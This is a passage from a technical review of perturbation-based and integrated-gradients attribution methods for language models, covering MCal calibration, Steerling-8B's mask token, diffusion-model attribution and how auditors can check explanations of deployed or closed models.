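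**Results on explanations.** The only systematic evidence on how correcting the model affects explanations comes from brain scans. LIME and SHAP had better sufficiency on the corrected model than on the original. But MCal is trained to restore the original prediction when features are missing, so sufficiency should improve even for a random ranking. Comprehensiveness fell, which Sridhar and colleagues count as greater robustness but DeYoung and colleagues would count as a worse explanation. Both changes could mean only that the corrected model reacts less to any removal. Comparing LIME with a random ranking on the corrected model would show whether LIME's explanations had improved.

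For language, they show LIME scores from selected MedQA questions answered by GPT-4o-mini. In one question, the correction raised the scores of "hematuria" (blood in the urine) and "pain" and lowered that of "suprapubic", the location of the pain. They call the change potentially meaningful and say it needs review by medical experts and further tests of faithfulness. Experts could judge whether the highlighted words make medical sense, but not whether the model used them. So MCal has been shown to reduce missingness bias in language models, but it has not been shown to improve explanations of them.

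*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) shows that models give systematically unreliable probabilities on the altered inputs that explanation methods use. Their confidence can be a poor match for their accuracy even if the class shares are right.

### A mask token learned from the start

The diffusion language model Steerling-8B learned to handle masked tokens during pretraining. Madsen and colleagues can therefore use its mask token as the baseline for integrated gradients, which avoids the main objection to zero vectors and padding tokens. The loss in ability is tolerable, since Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, and its other interpretability features also contribute to this gap.

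The model in the Steerling paper was trained on real tokens and mask tokens, but not on the mixtures of the two that make up the integrated gradients path between them. The paper's description of the path as consisting of states the model was trained on is therefore inaccurate.

Even the start of the path may be rare. Training divides each text into blocks and draws a separate masking rate for each. If the rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the chance that all b tokens of a block are masked is

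∫₀¹ tᵇ dt = 1/(b + 1)

With a hypothetical block size of 31 tokens, the chance of masking every token is 1 in 32 for one block but about 1 in 33,000 for a three-block prompt. Masking a single word is much more common in this model's training than masking the whole prompt, so occlusion would make better use of that training than integrated gradients.

The paper defines a word's attribution as the change in the logit when a mask token replaces the word, which is occlusion. But it computes the scores with integrated gradients, and the two methods can give different results, as they did for f = x_1 · x_2. Its definition of faithfulness requires the input scores to predict the effects of masking, but the paper doesn't report how well they do. It illustrates the scores with one shaded prompt. Its four interpretability metrics all test another part of the model, the part that breaks predictions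 down into concepts such as topics. A simple test would be to mask each word in a thousand prompts and compare the changes in the logit with the scores.

*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) provides more evidence, though for a much smaller model. Aswal and Hudelot fine-tuned DiffuGPT-M, a diffusion model adapted from GPT-2, on logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists facts about invented categories and asks which of two descriptions fits a subject. The correct answer follows from a known chain of facts, and the other facts are distractors.

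Their method applied integrated gradients to activations inside the model, starting from the activations produced when the whole prompt is masked. They subtracted each token's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one to isolate the choice between the two. On the 286 puzzles that the model solved, the positive scores were concentrated on the correct chain well above chance, and more than on an equal number of randomly chosen facts. On 69 puzzles that it answered incorrectly, the scores were concentrated on the facts it had cited.

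This is encouraging, but a model could reach the right answer without using the whole chain. The masked prompt was the only baseline tested, so the result doesn't show that it works better than zero vectors. The analysis also left out the 145 of 500 puzzles on which the model produced neither kind of answer.

Diffusion models also complicate the choice of what to explain. They fill in an answer over many steps, and Nguyen points out that an auditor may want to explain an intermediate state instead of the final text. A score for an early step can be correct but still be of little use in explaining why the model produced its final answer.

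### Whether the verdict applies to the deployed model

The objection that the audited model has changed applies most strongly to ROAR, because none of its retrained models is the one in use and each learns from different data. ROAR can still support a general claim about attribution methods, but it is weak evidence about a particular model, since Recursive ROAR found that faithfulness varies between models.

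Counterfactual Training and masked fine-tuning both change the model, so it is best to deploy the version that was audited. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar require this, and a developer who plans ahead can realistically do it because the loss of accuracy is small. It doesn't help an outside auditor who has to judge someone else's model, or a regulator investigating last year's loan decisions, which the old model made.

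Such an auditor might fine-tune a copy with masks and argue that it is close enough to the original. Checking that the two give the same answers on ordinary texts is necessary but not sufficient. The two networks in the census experiment by Frye and colleagues nearly always agreed, although one had been trained not to depend on the entry for sex. Training with masks could also weaken the behaviour under investigation. Masking often removes a shortcut word, which trains the copy to use the rest of the text. The copy might therefore rely on the shortcut less than the original does, and the auditor would clear a model that should have failed. One could measure this effect by planting a shortcut in an ordinary classifier, fine-tuning a copy with masks and comparing how often each follows the shortcut when it contradicts the rest of the text.

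MCal handles this problem better because it leaves the original weights unchanged. If the auditor corrects the outputs only for altered inputs, the model's output for every real message is the one users get. The score still depends on the corrected outputs, so it describes the model together with 20 or more numbers fitted by the auditor. That is acceptable if the correction brings the output closer to the model's response to an ordinary text without the word. Low missingness bias alone doesn't establish this. The auditor could check it on sentences that still read naturally after a word is deleted, by comparing the corrected output for the masked sentence with the uncorrected output for the shortened one.

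Steerling-8B doesn't have this problem when it is the model being audited, because its ability to handle gaps is part of the deployed system. Its scores are not evidence about any other model.

Many auditors can only send prompts to a company's model and read the replies, so they can't retrain it, fine-tune it or compute integrated gradients. MCal doesn't need the weights, but it needs a logit for each possible answer, and Sridhar and colleagues leave the case without logits to future work. Log probabilities would also work, because they differ from the logits only by a constant shared by all the answers.

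If the company provides neither, the auditor could estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times. With 100 replies, the estimate for an answer with a true probability of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.05, so sampling error would hide small scores. If an answer never appears, its estimated probability is zero, which has no usable logarithm. LIME would also need 100 replies for each of its altered texts.

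An auditor without access to a model's weights or logits can still tell the model in the prompt that words may have been removed. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar suggest this for models that follow instructions, citing a prompt with the sentence "The following content may contain redacted information marked with [REDACTED]". The auditor should put the same sentence before the intact text, because otherwise the comparison would also measure the effect of adding the sentence. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar didn't test whether the sentence reduces removal artefacts, but an auditor can run a basic check by redacting words such as "the" and seeing whether the answers still shift towards one class.
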